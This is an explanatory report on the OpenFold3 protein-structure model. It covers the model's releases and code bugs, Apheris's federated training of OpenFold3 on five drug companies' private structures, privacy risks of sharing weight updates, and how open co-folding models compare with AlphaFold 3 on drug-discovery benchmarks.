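The program limits a structure to 20 chains before cropping it. In a PDB file, a single metal ion can count as a chain, so an RNA molecule surrounded by ions might use up the limit and lose part of its surroundings. OpenFold counted only proteins, DNA and RNA toward the limit. *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*, by consortium member Tamarind Bio, suggests this is the likely reason for the first preview's good results on RNA.

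Programming errors are hard to find in this kind of work because the model usually keeps running. One part of the first preview's code was supposed to check whether two amino acids belonged to the same chain. It should have tested whether their chain numbers were equal, but it multiplied them instead. For two amino acids in chain 1, the result is 1, which happens to be right. For one in chain 1 and one in chain 2, it is 2, when it should be 0. The program kept running and trained the network on slightly wrong information. The only symptom would have been somewhat worse predictions, which could have had many other causes.

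The team found this error and several others before training the second preview. Another had distorted the confidence scores, and OpenFold's *Releases* also lists a correction to the formula for ranking samples. Publishing the code helped, because outside users wrote some of the fixes, including the one to the ranking formula.

### The releases so far

OpenFold released the first preview on 28 October 2025, with code and weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Companies could use and change it but could not rebuild it, because the training data was missing. OpenFold's page for the weights listed the remaining work as releasing that data, providing training instructions, and matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy on every type of molecule.

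The OpenFold Consortium published the second preview in March 2026, with new weights, updated code, the training data and the scripts it had used to evaluate the model.

| Part | First preview (October 2025) | Second preview (March 2026) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Yes | Yes, updated | Apache 2.0 |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, newly trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Training code | Yes, with little guidance | Yes, with instructions | Apache 2.0 |
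| Training data | No | Yes | CC BY 4.0 |

The data has the same kind of Creative Commons licence as AlphaFold 2's weights. Anyone can download it from Amazon's cloud without an account, according to the OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data*. This release made OpenFold3 fully open in the sense used here. The team describes it as the only open model of near AlphaFold 3 quality that outsiders can retrain from scratch.

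Few groups could afford to train the model themselves. The OpenFold team trained its second preview for 155,000 steps on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors, whereas it had trained the first OpenFold on 44 older, slower ones. If each step used 256 crops, as AlphaFold 3's did, that makes about 40 million crops. In the technical report, the team thanks Novo Nordisk, Absci, Lawrence Livermore, the University of Bristol, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Gefion, a Danish supercomputer, for computing resources, so public institutions supplied part of the donated compute. The report also lists two contributors from Pfizer, which isn't on OpenFold's published member lists.

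The new code doesn't work with the old weights, so a company that had fine-tuned the first preview on its own structures had to either keep the old code as well or repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights.

A smaller release, version 0.4.1, added support for AMD's processors, with code from AMD. In June 2026, UCSF RBVI's *Progress in Structure Prediction and Mutation Visualization* noted that most recent changes concerned memory, speed and installation. The group, which develops software for viewing molecules at the University of California, San Francisco, had seen no improvements to the prediction method. Predictions made without an alignment, for instance, were still bad. But a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could now handle about 4,800 amino acids. The group also planned to train OpenFold3 further to account for the hydrogen atoms in ligands, something the group could not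 have done with AlphaFold 3.

The newest related model is OpenBind-0, released in August 2026 under Apache 2.0 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). It comes from OpenBind, a British project that is collecting data on how drugs bind to proteins and counts Mohammed AlQuraishi among its leaders. Its design is based on OpenFold3, but it was trained on PDB structures published up to June 2025. OpenFold had kept to AlphaFold 3's cutoff of September 2021, which makes comparisons with AlphaFold 3 fairer but leaves out almost four years of data. OpenBind-0 also adjusts the atoms during the diffusion steps to prevent impossible chemistry, which raised the share of poses that were both accurate and physically plausible.

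OpenFold's documentation still called its model "OpenFold3-preview" that month. With version 0.4.1, OpenFold said it had yet to fully match AlphaFold 3 or finish a procedure for training on data from outside the PDB. That procedure is what a drug company with a private archive most needs. The OpenFold training guide explains how to train on the public PDB set, either from scratch or from the released weights, but companies that want to use their own structures have had to work out more of the process themselves. Apheris appears to have done some of this, since the release notes credit a user called "avelinoapheris" with small fixes for fine-tuning.

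## How do drug companies train an open model on data they will not share?

Five drug companies have jointly trained OpenFold3 on their private protein structures without seeing one another's data. Each company trained a copy of the model on its own computers and sent out only the changes to the weights. Software from Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the project, combined the changes into one model. Apheris reports that this model places ligands correctly far more often than any public model it tested. The companies own the new model and are not sharing it.

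### Few public structures contain a drug

The PDB now holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. About 3,000 of those were added after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. OpenFold3 has the same cutoff, so about 7,600 were available to train it.

Drug companies have many more of these structures. When chemists are improving a molecule, their colleagues may measure successive versions in the protein's pocket to see how each change affects the pose. Companies keep these structures private to avoid revealing their targets. In the Nature extract published by Human Progress, John Karanicolas, AbbVie's head of computational drug discovery, said that the PDB lacks "exactly the data that's present in our internal data".

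The five companies contributed 20,167 structures, which Apheris says roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training, though the real increase is probably smaller. Adding them to the 10,600 public structures does give about three times as many, but the public count includes only molecules that became drugs or were investigated as drugs. Most molecules in a company's archive never get that far, and the count leaves out the drug-like molecules in the PDB that also failed to. Many of the private structures may also show the same protein with slightly different molecules, so they would add less variety than the same number of unrelated structures.

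A company can get some benefit from its own structures without partners. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes a case in which OpenFold3 placed a ligand badly in the human protein phosphodiesterase 10. Apheris fine-tuned the model on ten structures of that protein, which took 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost less than $100. The model then found the right pose and did better on 17 structures that Apheris had kept out of training. This works when a company already has structures of the protein it cares about. When it starts on a new protein, it may have none, though a competitor might have some.

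### The companies and their intermediary

The AISB Network has nine member companies, and each chooses which projects to join. Apheris supplies the software and organises the planning, contracts and approvals. It has no drug projects of its own, so the members don't have to trust a competitor to run the work.

The first project, the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, started in March 2025 with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, according to Fierce Biotech's *BMS and Takeda dive into AI data pool*. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia helped adapt the model.

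Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson also belong to OpenFold. AbbVie and Takeda aren't on its published member lists, but the licence still lets them build on OpenFold3. They can't free-ride on the AISB Network in the same way, because only the companies that take part in a project receive the resulting model. Each of the five contributed about 4,000 structures on average and received a model also trained on about 16,000 from the others.

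### Averaging the changes

Federated learning is joint training in which each party keeps its data and sends out only changes to the model's weights. The simplest version is federated averaging:

1. A coordinating computer sends every company the same weights.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own structures for a set number of steps.
3. Each company works out how much every weight has changed and sends the changes to the coordinator.
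4. The coordinator averages the changes, adds the average to the old weights and sends the result back. The next round then begins.

For a single weight w and K companies, the calculation in the fourth step is:

w(new) = w(old) + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + p_KΔ_K

Each Δ is the change one company made, and each p is that company's share of the average. The shares add up to 1. In the standard method, a company's share is its fraction of all the training examples.

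Suppose Company A has 6,000 structures and Company B has 2,000, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A certain weight starts at 0.50. Training at A raises it to 0.58, a change of +0.08, and training at B lowers it to 0.46, a change of −0.04. The new weight is:

0.50 + (0.75 × 0.08) + (0.25 × −0.04) = 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.55

If the two companies had equal shares, the result would be 0.52. The choice of shares therefore determines how much the company with more data influences the model. Apheris says it wanted all five companies to contribute equally, which suggests equal shares, but it may have meant only that each should do the same number of training steps.

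If the companies averaged their copies of the model after every training step, the result would be close to that of training on their pooled data. But the model is too large to exchange that often. When the companies train for several steps between exchanges, the copies diverge as each adapts to its own company's proteins, and the average of two well-trained copies may be worse than either.

Apheris measured this effect on public data before the real run, as it describes in Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud*. It used Boltz-1, the open model from MIT, and divided the data and eight processors among simulated companies:

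| Simulated companies | Examples per step at each company | Steps between exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 10 | As good as ordinary training |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | Worse |
| 8 | 32 | 10 | As good as ordinary training |
| 8 | 16 | 5 | As good as ordinary training |
| 8 | 32 | 40 | Training collapsed |

With only 16 examples per step (assuming each processor handled one at a time), a company's changes to the model depended too much on which examples happened to come up. Using more examples made the changes steadier, and exchanging the changes more often gave the copies less time to drift apart.

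These runs were short, at 1,200 steps, and every simulated company had the same mixture of data, while real companies work on different proteins. Apheris came closer to real conditions with OpenFold3 by giving one simulated company the original PDB training set and the other only structures from after 2023. The average training error was about what ordinary training would give. However, training error only measures how well a model fits examples it has already seen, and a bookkeeping fault initially kept Apheris from interpreting the model's scores on new examples.

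The same experiments showed two risks of fine-tuning. When Apheris trained OpenFold3 on the newer structures alone, the model began to memorise them within about 750 steps. When Apheris used only single proteins with ligands, the model got better at predicting ligand shapes but worse at predicting protein shapes.

### Exchanging changes less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a version of federated learning that lets the companies train for longer between exchanges. The coordinator still averages their changes, but it doesn't simply add the average to the weights. It scales the average by a learning rate, η, and carries over part of the previous rounds' movement. This second part is the momentum, and the number β sets how much of it to keep. In a slightly simplified form, with Δ now standing for the average change:

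m(new) = β × m(old) + Δ

w(new) = w(old) + η × m(new)

For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.50, with η = 0.8 and β = 0.1. If the companies' average change in the first round is +0.05, the weight moves by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, to 0.54. If the average change in the second round is +0.03, the coordinator adds a tenth of the earlier 0.05 to get 0.035, and the weight moves by 0.8 × 0.035 = 0.028, to 0.568. Changes that go in the same direction every round build up, while those that keep reversing partly cancel. With η = 1 and β = 0, the method is the same as federated averaging.

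Apheris tried DiLoCo with eight simulated companies that exchanged changes every 40 steps, the interval at which federated averaging had collapsed. Momentum values of 0.75 to 0.9, which are common for language models, worked badly. With momentum at 0.1, the model's results stayed close to those of ordinary training, although the companies exchanged changes only an eighth as often as in the five-step version of federated averaging. Apheris stopped that run early and calls the finding tentative.

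Researchers at Google devised federated averaging, and others at Google DeepMind devised DiLoCo. Google published both methods, so the drug companies can use them without asking permission.

### A month on 80 processors

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each of the five companies in the joint training used 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, rented from Amazon, inside its own secure environment. The 80 processors ran for nearly a month.

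The companies had prepared their structures in different ways over the years, so they first agreed on a common format, common quality thresholds and rules for what to include. Each company then checked its own data, because nobody could inspect all of it. Their security departments had to approve the software, which could make outgoing connections but not receive incoming ones. Apheris also found that a fault in a package used by NVIDIA's federated-learning software made the coordinator use more memory every round until it crashed, and it contributed the fix to the open-source project.

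During training, the companies combined their model changes every 10 steps. Each company used at least 128 examples per step, accumulating eight batches on each of its 16 processors. That was twice as many examples as in the two-company test that had matched ordinary training. Apheris doesn't name the averaging method in its account, but plain federated averaging had worked under similar conditions.

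Each set of changes is about 2 gigabytes. Apheris gives the network limit as "10 mb/s", so one upload takes 200 seconds if that means megabytes, or nearly half an hour if it means megabits. Sending the changes after every step would have required ten times as many uploads.

The companies trained in rounds, and no round could end until the slowest company had sent its changes. Apheris gives the example of four companies that finish a round in two minutes and a fifth that takes 24 seconds longer. Over 500 rounds, the delay would add up to more than three hours, and the four faster companies' 64 processors would sit idle for a sixth of the time. In practice, some companies had much slower connections than others, and engineers from Apheris, Amazon and the companies had to find and remove the bottleneck. Letting the faster companies go ahead would have saved time, but the model might then have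 been biased towards their data.

The computing was cheap compared with the cost of building OpenFold3. Eighty processors running for 30 days make 57,600 processor hours. At $2.50 an hour, the price used earlier to estimate OpenFold's donated compute, that comes to:

57,600 × $2.50 = $144,000, or about $29,000 per company

Even three times that amount would be trivial for a large drug company. The estimate leaves out staff time and whatever Apheris charges, and the structures must have cost far more to measure. But because the five companies had OpenFold3 to start with, they could adapt it for a tiny fraction of the roughly $17 million of computing that went into it.

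Apheris says the project took less than ten weeks, but it counts from the signing of the contract on one page and from the first joint training run on another, so the figure is only a rough guide. Its account of the month-long run dates from around March 2026, when OpenFold released its second preview. The results below are for a model based on that preview, so they may come from a later run.

### Did the model get better?

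The companies set aside 1,056 of their private structures for testing. Two Apheris papers report the results. *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after joint training, and *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data* adds the average for public models on the same test. The figures for the best public model are estimates based on Apheris' reported lead of 11 percentage points on interfaces and 10 on poses.

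| Model | Interface lDDT of 0.8 or more | Ligand RMSD of 2 Å or less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Best public model | about 41% | about 37% |
| OpenFold3 after joint training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Joint training raised the number of correct poses from about 305 to 494. Apheris counted only each model's top-ranked prediction, so some of the improvement could come from better ranking, which was a known weakness of OpenFold3.

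OpenFold3 gained 17.9 points on poses, but it started below the average public model, and about 8 of those points only brought it level with the best one. For a company that could use any public model, the benefit is therefore about 10 points. That is still a large improvement, and the best public model might also improve if the companies trained it on the same structures.

Apheris also reports that the joint model did better than any model trained on a single company's structures, but its summaries don't include the size of the difference. This comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to join, since it could train a model on its own structures alone. Predictions of how proteins bind to each other improved too, although the companies hadn't trained the model for that.

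More than half of the top-ranked poses were still wrong. In a presentation, Apheris (2024) said the network aimed for precision similar to that of X-ray crystallography.

### How much of the lead could be chance?

A different set of 1,056 structures would have given somewhat different percentages. The standard error measures how much a success rate p is likely to vary with the choice of n test cases:

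standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For the joint model's poses, p is 0.468 and n is 1,056, so the standard error is 0.015, or 1.5 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the joint model's true success rate is probably between 44% and 50%.

The best public model's score has a similar margin of error. Combining the two margins gives a lead over it of 10 points, plus or minus about 4. The gain over the original OpenFold3 is 18 points, also plus or minus about 4. The actual margins are probably smaller, because the calculation assumes the models were scored on separate tests, when they were scored on the same one.

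But the calculation also assumes that the structures are independent. Drug companies often measure one protein with dozens of similar molecules, and a model that gets one of these right will probably get most of the others right too. In an extreme case, where the structures come in groups of five and a model gets each group either all right or all wrong, the test has only about 211 independent cases. The margin of error on the 10-point lead then grows to about 9 points, so the joint model would probably still be ahead, but its lead could be tiny.

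### How fair was the test?

Drug companies often work on the same proteins, so even if AbbVie holds a structure back for testing, Takeda's training set might contain almost the same protein and ligand. A researcher with access to all the data would look for such pairs and put both structures in the training set or both in the test set. Nobody had that access, so the companies agreed on a standard for splitting their data without seeing one another's.

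Companies could keep test proteins out of training by sorting proteins into public, numbered families and agreeing in advance which families to reserve for testing. If every company reserves family 17, none of them trains on it, and none has to reveal whether it has any structures from it. Apheris' summaries give the purpose of the actual rule, which was to prevent leakage, but not the rule itself. What the result means depends on that rule. If it kept whole families out of training, the result suggests that the model can handle new targets. If the model had trained on the test proteins with other ligands, the result shows mainly that it helps with projects already under way.

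Even with a perfect split, the test somewhat favours the joint model. The training and test structures came from the same five companies, which tend to return to certain kinds of protein and chemistry. The joint model was trained on thousands of examples of that work that the public models did not have. The test is still a reasonable measure of whether the model helps the five companies, since their next projects will probably resemble their last ones. It is a weaker measure of how the model would perform at a company outside the group. The group could measure that by training on four companies' structures and testing on the fifth's.

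Apheris also benefits commercially from good results, which bring in customers and new network members. In October 2026 it launched Foundry, software that drug companies can use to run models and train them further, including models from its networks. OpenFold's Woody Sherman told Drug Discovery Online in 2025 that the model's performance would be public. The headline figures are now public, and Ewen Callaway covered the project for Nature in September 2026. But outsiders can't rerun the test, because they have neither the model nor the structures.

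Each of the five companies has the joint model and its own structures, so it can test the model on them. Apheris says one requirement was that the companies could compare the joint model with their internal models. Three of the five have since joined the network's next project, which they would be unlikely to do if the first model had failed on their own data. Their decision is therefore better evidence of the model's performance than Apheris' marketing.

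The comparison probably leaves out AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE because of Google's restrictions. Beating "every public model tested" therefore doesn't show that the five companies have caught up with Google.

### Who owns the result?

The weights belong to the participating companies. Their contracts separate what each company brought to the project, such as its structures, from what they created together. OpenFold3's licence lets anyone change the model and keep the new version private, whereas some open-source licences require people who distribute a changed version to publish it on the same terms.

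OpenFold therefore doesn't get the improved weights back. AlQuraishi's laboratory has learned how the model behaves in joint training, and the open-source projects have received some code fixes. If a 10-point lead over public models holds up, the companies' best version of OpenFold3 is already considerably better than the one everyone else can download.

### Can changes to the weights give away a structure?

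The structures never leave the company, but the weight changes computed from them can reveal something about them. For example, a very small network might multiply its input x by a weight w and add a number b. Training adjusts w in proportion to e × x and b in proportion to e, where e depends on the size of the network's error. If x is 3 and e is 0.2, the two adjustments are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.2. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second and get 3, the private input.

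Averaging makes this harder. If we add a second example with x = 5 and e = −0.1, the adjustments add up to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for w and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for b. Dividing them gives 1, which is neither input. In the real run, each set of changes came from at least 1,280 examples, so simple division would be useless. More elaborate attacks use a computer to search for inputs that would have produced the same changes. These also get harder as the number of examples grows, but nobody can rule them out completely.

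When only two companies take part, each can work out the other's changes. In the earlier example, A knows that the weight went from 0.50 to 0.55 and that its own contribution was +0.06. B must have contributed −0.01, and since B's share was a quarter, B's change was −0.04. With five companies, each can work out only the combined contribution of the other four. The coordinator, however, normally receives every company's changes separately.

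An earlier project, MELLODDY, protected against this with cryptography. Ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict the results of their laboratory tests on molecules. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023) reports that the platform combined the companies' contributions cryptographically after every round. Methods of this kind let a coordinator calculate the total without reading the separate contributions. Apheris calls its own method of combining changes "privacy-preserving", but its account of the run doesn't explain how the method works.

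The finished model can also leak information, because models often do unusually well on examples they trained on. If the joint model predicts a certain protein far better than the public OpenFold3 does, one of the five companies could suspect that another had been studying that protein. It could then enter molecules it thinks its competitor might be using and look for unusually confident predictions. Having to guess the molecules limits what it could learn, but even knowing which protein a competitor is targeting can be valuable. Keeping the weights private protects the companies only from outsiders.

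Apheris says it tested its models by attacking them and confirmed that they do not leak sensitive information or let anyone reconstruct private data. In its description of the network, Apheris doesn't name the attacks or say how hard the testers tried. Failed attacks can't confirm that the data is safe, because a different attack might work. Researchers elsewhere still treat the problem as unsolved. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that it and Argonne, another US national laboratory, have developed extra privacy controls for federated learning, along with tags for tracing who has used a model.

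The companies evidently consider the risk acceptable. Their security departments examined the software before approving it, and each company can decide which calculations others may run on its data. A company could also leave out its most sensitive structures. If companies did so, the model has learned less about their newest projects than one might expect from the total of 20,167 structures.

### From poses to binding affinity

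The network's second project is AISB Bind, in which AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. They want it to be accurate enough for virtual screening (searching large collections of molecules for ones that bind) and lead optimisation (improving a promising molecule step by step).

The four companies are contributing protein structures, measurements of affinity and potency, and the results of high-throughput screening, in which robots test huge numbers of molecules against a protein. Apheris counts more than 100 million private binding measurements in its networks, or about 5,000 for every private structure.

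The PDB shows ligands that did bind, so a co-folding model trained on it has hardly any examples of molecules that don't. This is one reason it will predict a pose for any molecule the user enters. Screening results can supply the missing examples, because most molecules in a screen don't bind to the target. But the results also contain errors. For example, a molecule that would have bound may be recorded as a non-binder because it didn't dissolve properly.

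Combining the measurements will be harder than combining structures. Distances in a structure mean the same thing at every company, but two companies can test the same molecule under different conditions and get different potencies. MELLODDY, which used more than 2.6 billion measurements, had the same problem. Its ten companies shared what their models learned about molecules in general, but each kept a separate model for predicting the results of its own tests. All ten saw some improvement. The AISB Bind companies want a single shared model, so they will have to find another way to reconcile their measurements.

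## How accurate are the open models on real drug problems?

The latest OpenFold3 preview comes close to AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of target, but is further behind on small-molecule ligands and antibodies, which matter a great deal to drug companies. Even matching AlphaFold 3 would not be enough for the hardest drug projects, because AlphaFold 3 gets about seven in ten poses wrong when a ligand and its pocket are unlike anything in the training data. Its confidence scores also do little to help identify which molecules bind.

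### OpenFold3 against AlphaFold 3

In March 2026 OpenFold announced that the second preview was competitive with AlphaFold 3 across a broad set of tasks. The OpenFold3 Team was more cautious in the technical report, writing that no reproduction, including its own, had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule.

The team used three test sets. FoldBench is a public collection that covers many types of molecule, Runs N' Poses contains proteins with ligands, and the third is the antibody set DeepMind used for AlphaFold 3.

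| Target | Test set | Second preview compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | FoldBench | Level or slightly ahead |
| Protein with RNA | FoldBench | Level or slightly ahead |
| Protein pairs | FoldBench | Slightly behind |
| Protein with DNA | FoldBench | Slightly behind |
| DNA or RNA alone | FoldBench | Slightly behind |
| Protein with a ligand | Runs N' Poses | Behind |
| Antibody with its target | DeepMind's antibody set | Behind |

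Most of the FoldBench differences are small enough to be due to chance. On ligands, OpenFold3 did about as well as Protenix-v1, another open rebuild of AlphaFold 3. It also performed similarly to Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, although Boltz-2's training data runs to June 2023, almost two years past OpenFold3's cutoff. The team thinks newer data would improve OpenFold3 too.

In *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v1 and two other models on FoldBench, with 25 predictions per target. They counted a ligand pose as correct if its RMSD was below 2 ångströms and its interface lDDT was above 0.8. AlphaFold 3 got 61.2% right and Protenix-v1 62.7%. For protein pairs they used DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the predicted fit between two proteins matches the measured one. AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v1 both scored at least 0.23,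 which counts as acceptable, on about 74% of pairs. OpenFold3 wasn't in this comparison, but its scores are probably similar, given how close it came to Protenix-v1 in its own team's tests.

Antibodies are harder to predict because the loops that bind the target vary so much from one antibody to the next. Extra attempts help, so the OpenFold3 Team ran OpenFold3, Protenix-v1 and AlphaFold 3 from up to 1,000 random starts instead of the usual five. OpenFold3 kept improving, but more slowly than AlphaFold 3. Its best structures improved faster than Protenix-v1's, but Protenix-v1 did better on the structures each model ranked first. OpenFold3 is weak at ranking its own structures for antibodies, as it is for ligands.

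*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the paper on the open model OpenDDE, reports a much worse antibody result for OpenFold3. On a new set of antibody structures, OpenFold3 reached an acceptable DockQ score in only 21.9% of cases, compared with 50.0% for Protenix-v1 and 25.0% for Boltz-1. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenFold3 Team's tests, in which the second preview generally beat Boltz-1. The OpenDDE developers may have tested the first preview instead.

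Drug companies are also interested in proteins that change shape, because some have a "cryptic" pocket that opens only when a ligand binds. *ConforNets* (2026), a paper from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory, compares an OpenFold3 preview with AlphaFold 3 on 34 such proteins. Within five attempts, OpenFold3 found the open shape for 63.7% of them and AlphaFold 3 for 52.9%. Both found the closed shape for only about 30%. On 30 membrane transporters, AlphaFold 3 did better, scoring 30.0% to OpenFold3's 24.3%. The researchers could run AlphaFold 3 only once because Google's server limits use, so they treat the comparison as a check that the two models behave alike, not as evidence that OpenFold3 is better.

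### Why high scores on older tests mislead

AlphaFold 3's best-known result on ligands is that it outperformed docking on the PoseBusters benchmark. The tested version was trained only on structures older than those in the benchmark, so the answers weren't in its training data. But a new structure often closely resembles an old one. It may show a protein that has been in the PDB for decades, bound to a ligand that differs by a few atoms from one already there. A model can predict the new pose correctly by reproducing the old one.

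Suppose a test has 100 structures, of which 80 resemble something in the training data. A model gets 80% of the familiar ones right and 30% of the others:

(80 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.3) = 64 + 6 = 70 correct

The headline score is 70%, but a company working on a new kind of target should expect closer to 30%, a drop the headline score doesn't show.

Runs N' Poses separates the familiar cases from the unfamiliar ones. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures from after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, each with a score for its similarity to the training data. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sets out the calculation. It compares the measured ligand with a ligand from the training data after laying one over the other:

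similarity = c × [½F + ½(1 − P)]

- **F** is roughly the share of chemical features, such as rings and charged groups, that coincide in the two ligands.
- **P** is the share of the test ligand's volume that sticks out beyond the training ligand.
- **c** is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that also line the training ligand's pocket.

If F is 0.6, P is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.35, or 35%. The benchmark calculates this score for the training ligands and keeps the highest one. Because of c, a ligand that appears in the training data in a completely different pocket still counts as unfamiliar.

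Jang and colleagues tested four models on the least familiar ligands, those with a similarity below 20%. They used the same definition of a correct pose as for FoldBench, so the two sets of scores show roughly how much accuracy falls:

| Model | FoldBench (526 ligands) | Runs N' Poses, similarity below 20% (90 ligands) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
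| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

Every model loses more than half its accuracy on the 90 ligands in the last column. That drop is far too large to be chance, but the order of the top three could be, because with so few ligands each score has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The OpenFold3 Team found that OpenFold3 performed much like Protenix-v1 at most levels of similarity, so it probably gets about a fifth of these ligands right.

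The five companies' private test, described in the previous section, had a similar result. Before joint training, OpenFold3 found the right pose for 28.9% of their structures. That is about half the rate of the four models in the table on FoldBench, even though the companies used the easier rule, which is based only on RMSD.

### A test on unpublished structures

The closest thing to a public test on a real drug project comes from researchers developing antiviral drugs against Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. They had measured the structures of about 1,000 small molecules bound to Mac1, including 551 they had never published. They gave AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 the protein's sequence and each molecule's formula, then compared the predictions with the measurements. They did not test OpenFold3.

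People often call this test prospective, which is true only in a limited sense because the researchers already had the measurements when they ran the models. But the models couldn't have been trained on the structures, since nobody outside the project had seen them, and the molecules were a fair sample of what chemists make while improving a drug.

For 489 molecules, the measured structure was clear enough to judge the predicted pose. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of them within 2 ångströms of the measured position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. The docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%, although the researchers had given it a measured structure of Mac1 with another inhibitor in the pocket.

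These scores are far higher than those for the least familiar ligands in Runs N' Poses, probably because the protein was familiar. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoffs. Most of the new molecules also belonged to four chemical families. But within the set, AlphaFold 3 did no better on molecules that resembled a training ligand than on those that didn't. It could predict how new molecules bind in a pocket that appeared many times in its training data. Drug companies face the same task once a project is well under way.

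AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how the protein responds to the ligand. In 19 of the measured structures, the ligand had twisted a short piece of the protein's backbone. The model reproduced four of these twists and predicted eight more where there were none. In another 20 structures, a loop had moved by about 8 ångströms, and the model reproduced none of these movements. It still placed many of the ligands correctly. A chemist could therefore trust the pose and be misled about the space around it, which determines where there is room to extend the molecule.

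The researchers had also measured the potency of 202 of the molecules, or how much of each it took to halve Mac1's activity. Boltz-2 has a separate part that predicts potency, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. AlphaFold 3 doesn't make this prediction, so the researchers tried its confidence score as a substitute, which had a correlation of 0.31. Docking scores did slightly worse, at 0.23.

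A correlation measures only whether a method ranks molecules in roughly the right order, so a method can score well even if its predicted potencies are far off. Boltz-2's predictions were off by a factor of about 15 on average, and they usually overestimated potency. When the researchers used the measured potencies to correct for this, the average error fell to a factor of about 3.5. A company could make that correction only after it had measurements of its own. Assigning every molecule the average potency of the whole set, which requires no model, would have given an error of about 4.8, so even the corrected predictions were only modestly better. The simple guess was hard to beat because the range of potencies was narrow.

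### Can the models find the molecules that bind?

All the Mac1 molecules were known to bind, but when a company screens for a new drug, most of its candidates don't. To test the models on this harder problem, the researchers went back to three earlier searches. In each one, a team had used docking to rank between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules, then made hundreds of them and tested which ones bound.

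The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| Target | Binders among molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 201 of 506 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 of 1,293 | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 of 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |

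AlphaFold 3's confidence score, which is designed to judge poses rather than binding, was close to useless for identifying which molecules bind, and slightly worse than chance for the dopamine receptor. Boltz-2 did better than docking on one target, worse on another and about the same on the third. Docking is also roughly 10,000 times faster, so it can search a library of a billion molecules, while co-folding models can only re-examine a shortlist.

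The comparison may be biased for or against docking. The researchers point out that the molecules were chosen using docking, which could favour it. But many of the non-binders are there because docking wrongly ranked them highly, which should make them especially hard for docking to reject. Three targets are also too few to show how the methods would do on others.

On this evidence, a company should not replace docking with a co-folding model in the early search for a drug, but it might gain by using both. On Mac1, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 tended to fail on the same molecules, while docking's errors were less correlated with theirs. Docking is therefore a better check on an AlphaFold 3 pose than Chai-1 is.

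Boltz-2, an open model, is the only one of the three co-folding models in the test that predicts affinity. Drug companies could not have got affinity predictions from AlphaFold 3 even if Google had allowed them to use its weights.

### Physics or recall?

Accuracy may fall on unfamiliar ligands because the models have learned something about the forces between atoms, but not enough. Or the models may mostly find a similar case in their training data and adapt it. The difference matters to a drug company because the same physics applies to a new target, but the training data may contain nothing similar enough to help.

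There is good evidence of recall. Hasyim cites experiments in which researchers changed the amino acids in a pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit, and the models sometimes put it there anyway. Models have also placed a ligand in a protein's main pocket when it binds somewhere else. The Mac1 results fit this explanation too. AlphaFold 3 could place a ligand correctly in a pocket whose shape it had predicted wrongly, which should be difficult for a method that calculates the forces between atoms.

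Hasyim looked for the answer in the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce. Running the model 25 times shows only its favourite shapes. Hasyim's method, transition path sampling, also finds the rare ones:

1. It starts with one prediction and the random numbers that produced it.
2. It slightly changes the random numbers from some step onwards, which gives a new and usually similar structure.
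3. It accepts or rejects the new structure by a rule that favours shapes it has rarely visited.
4. After thousands of rounds, it corrects for that rule, which leaves an estimate of how likely Boltz-2 is to produce each shape.

Hasyim then compared these likelihoods with experiments, and with calculations of each structure's energy from the forces between its atoms.

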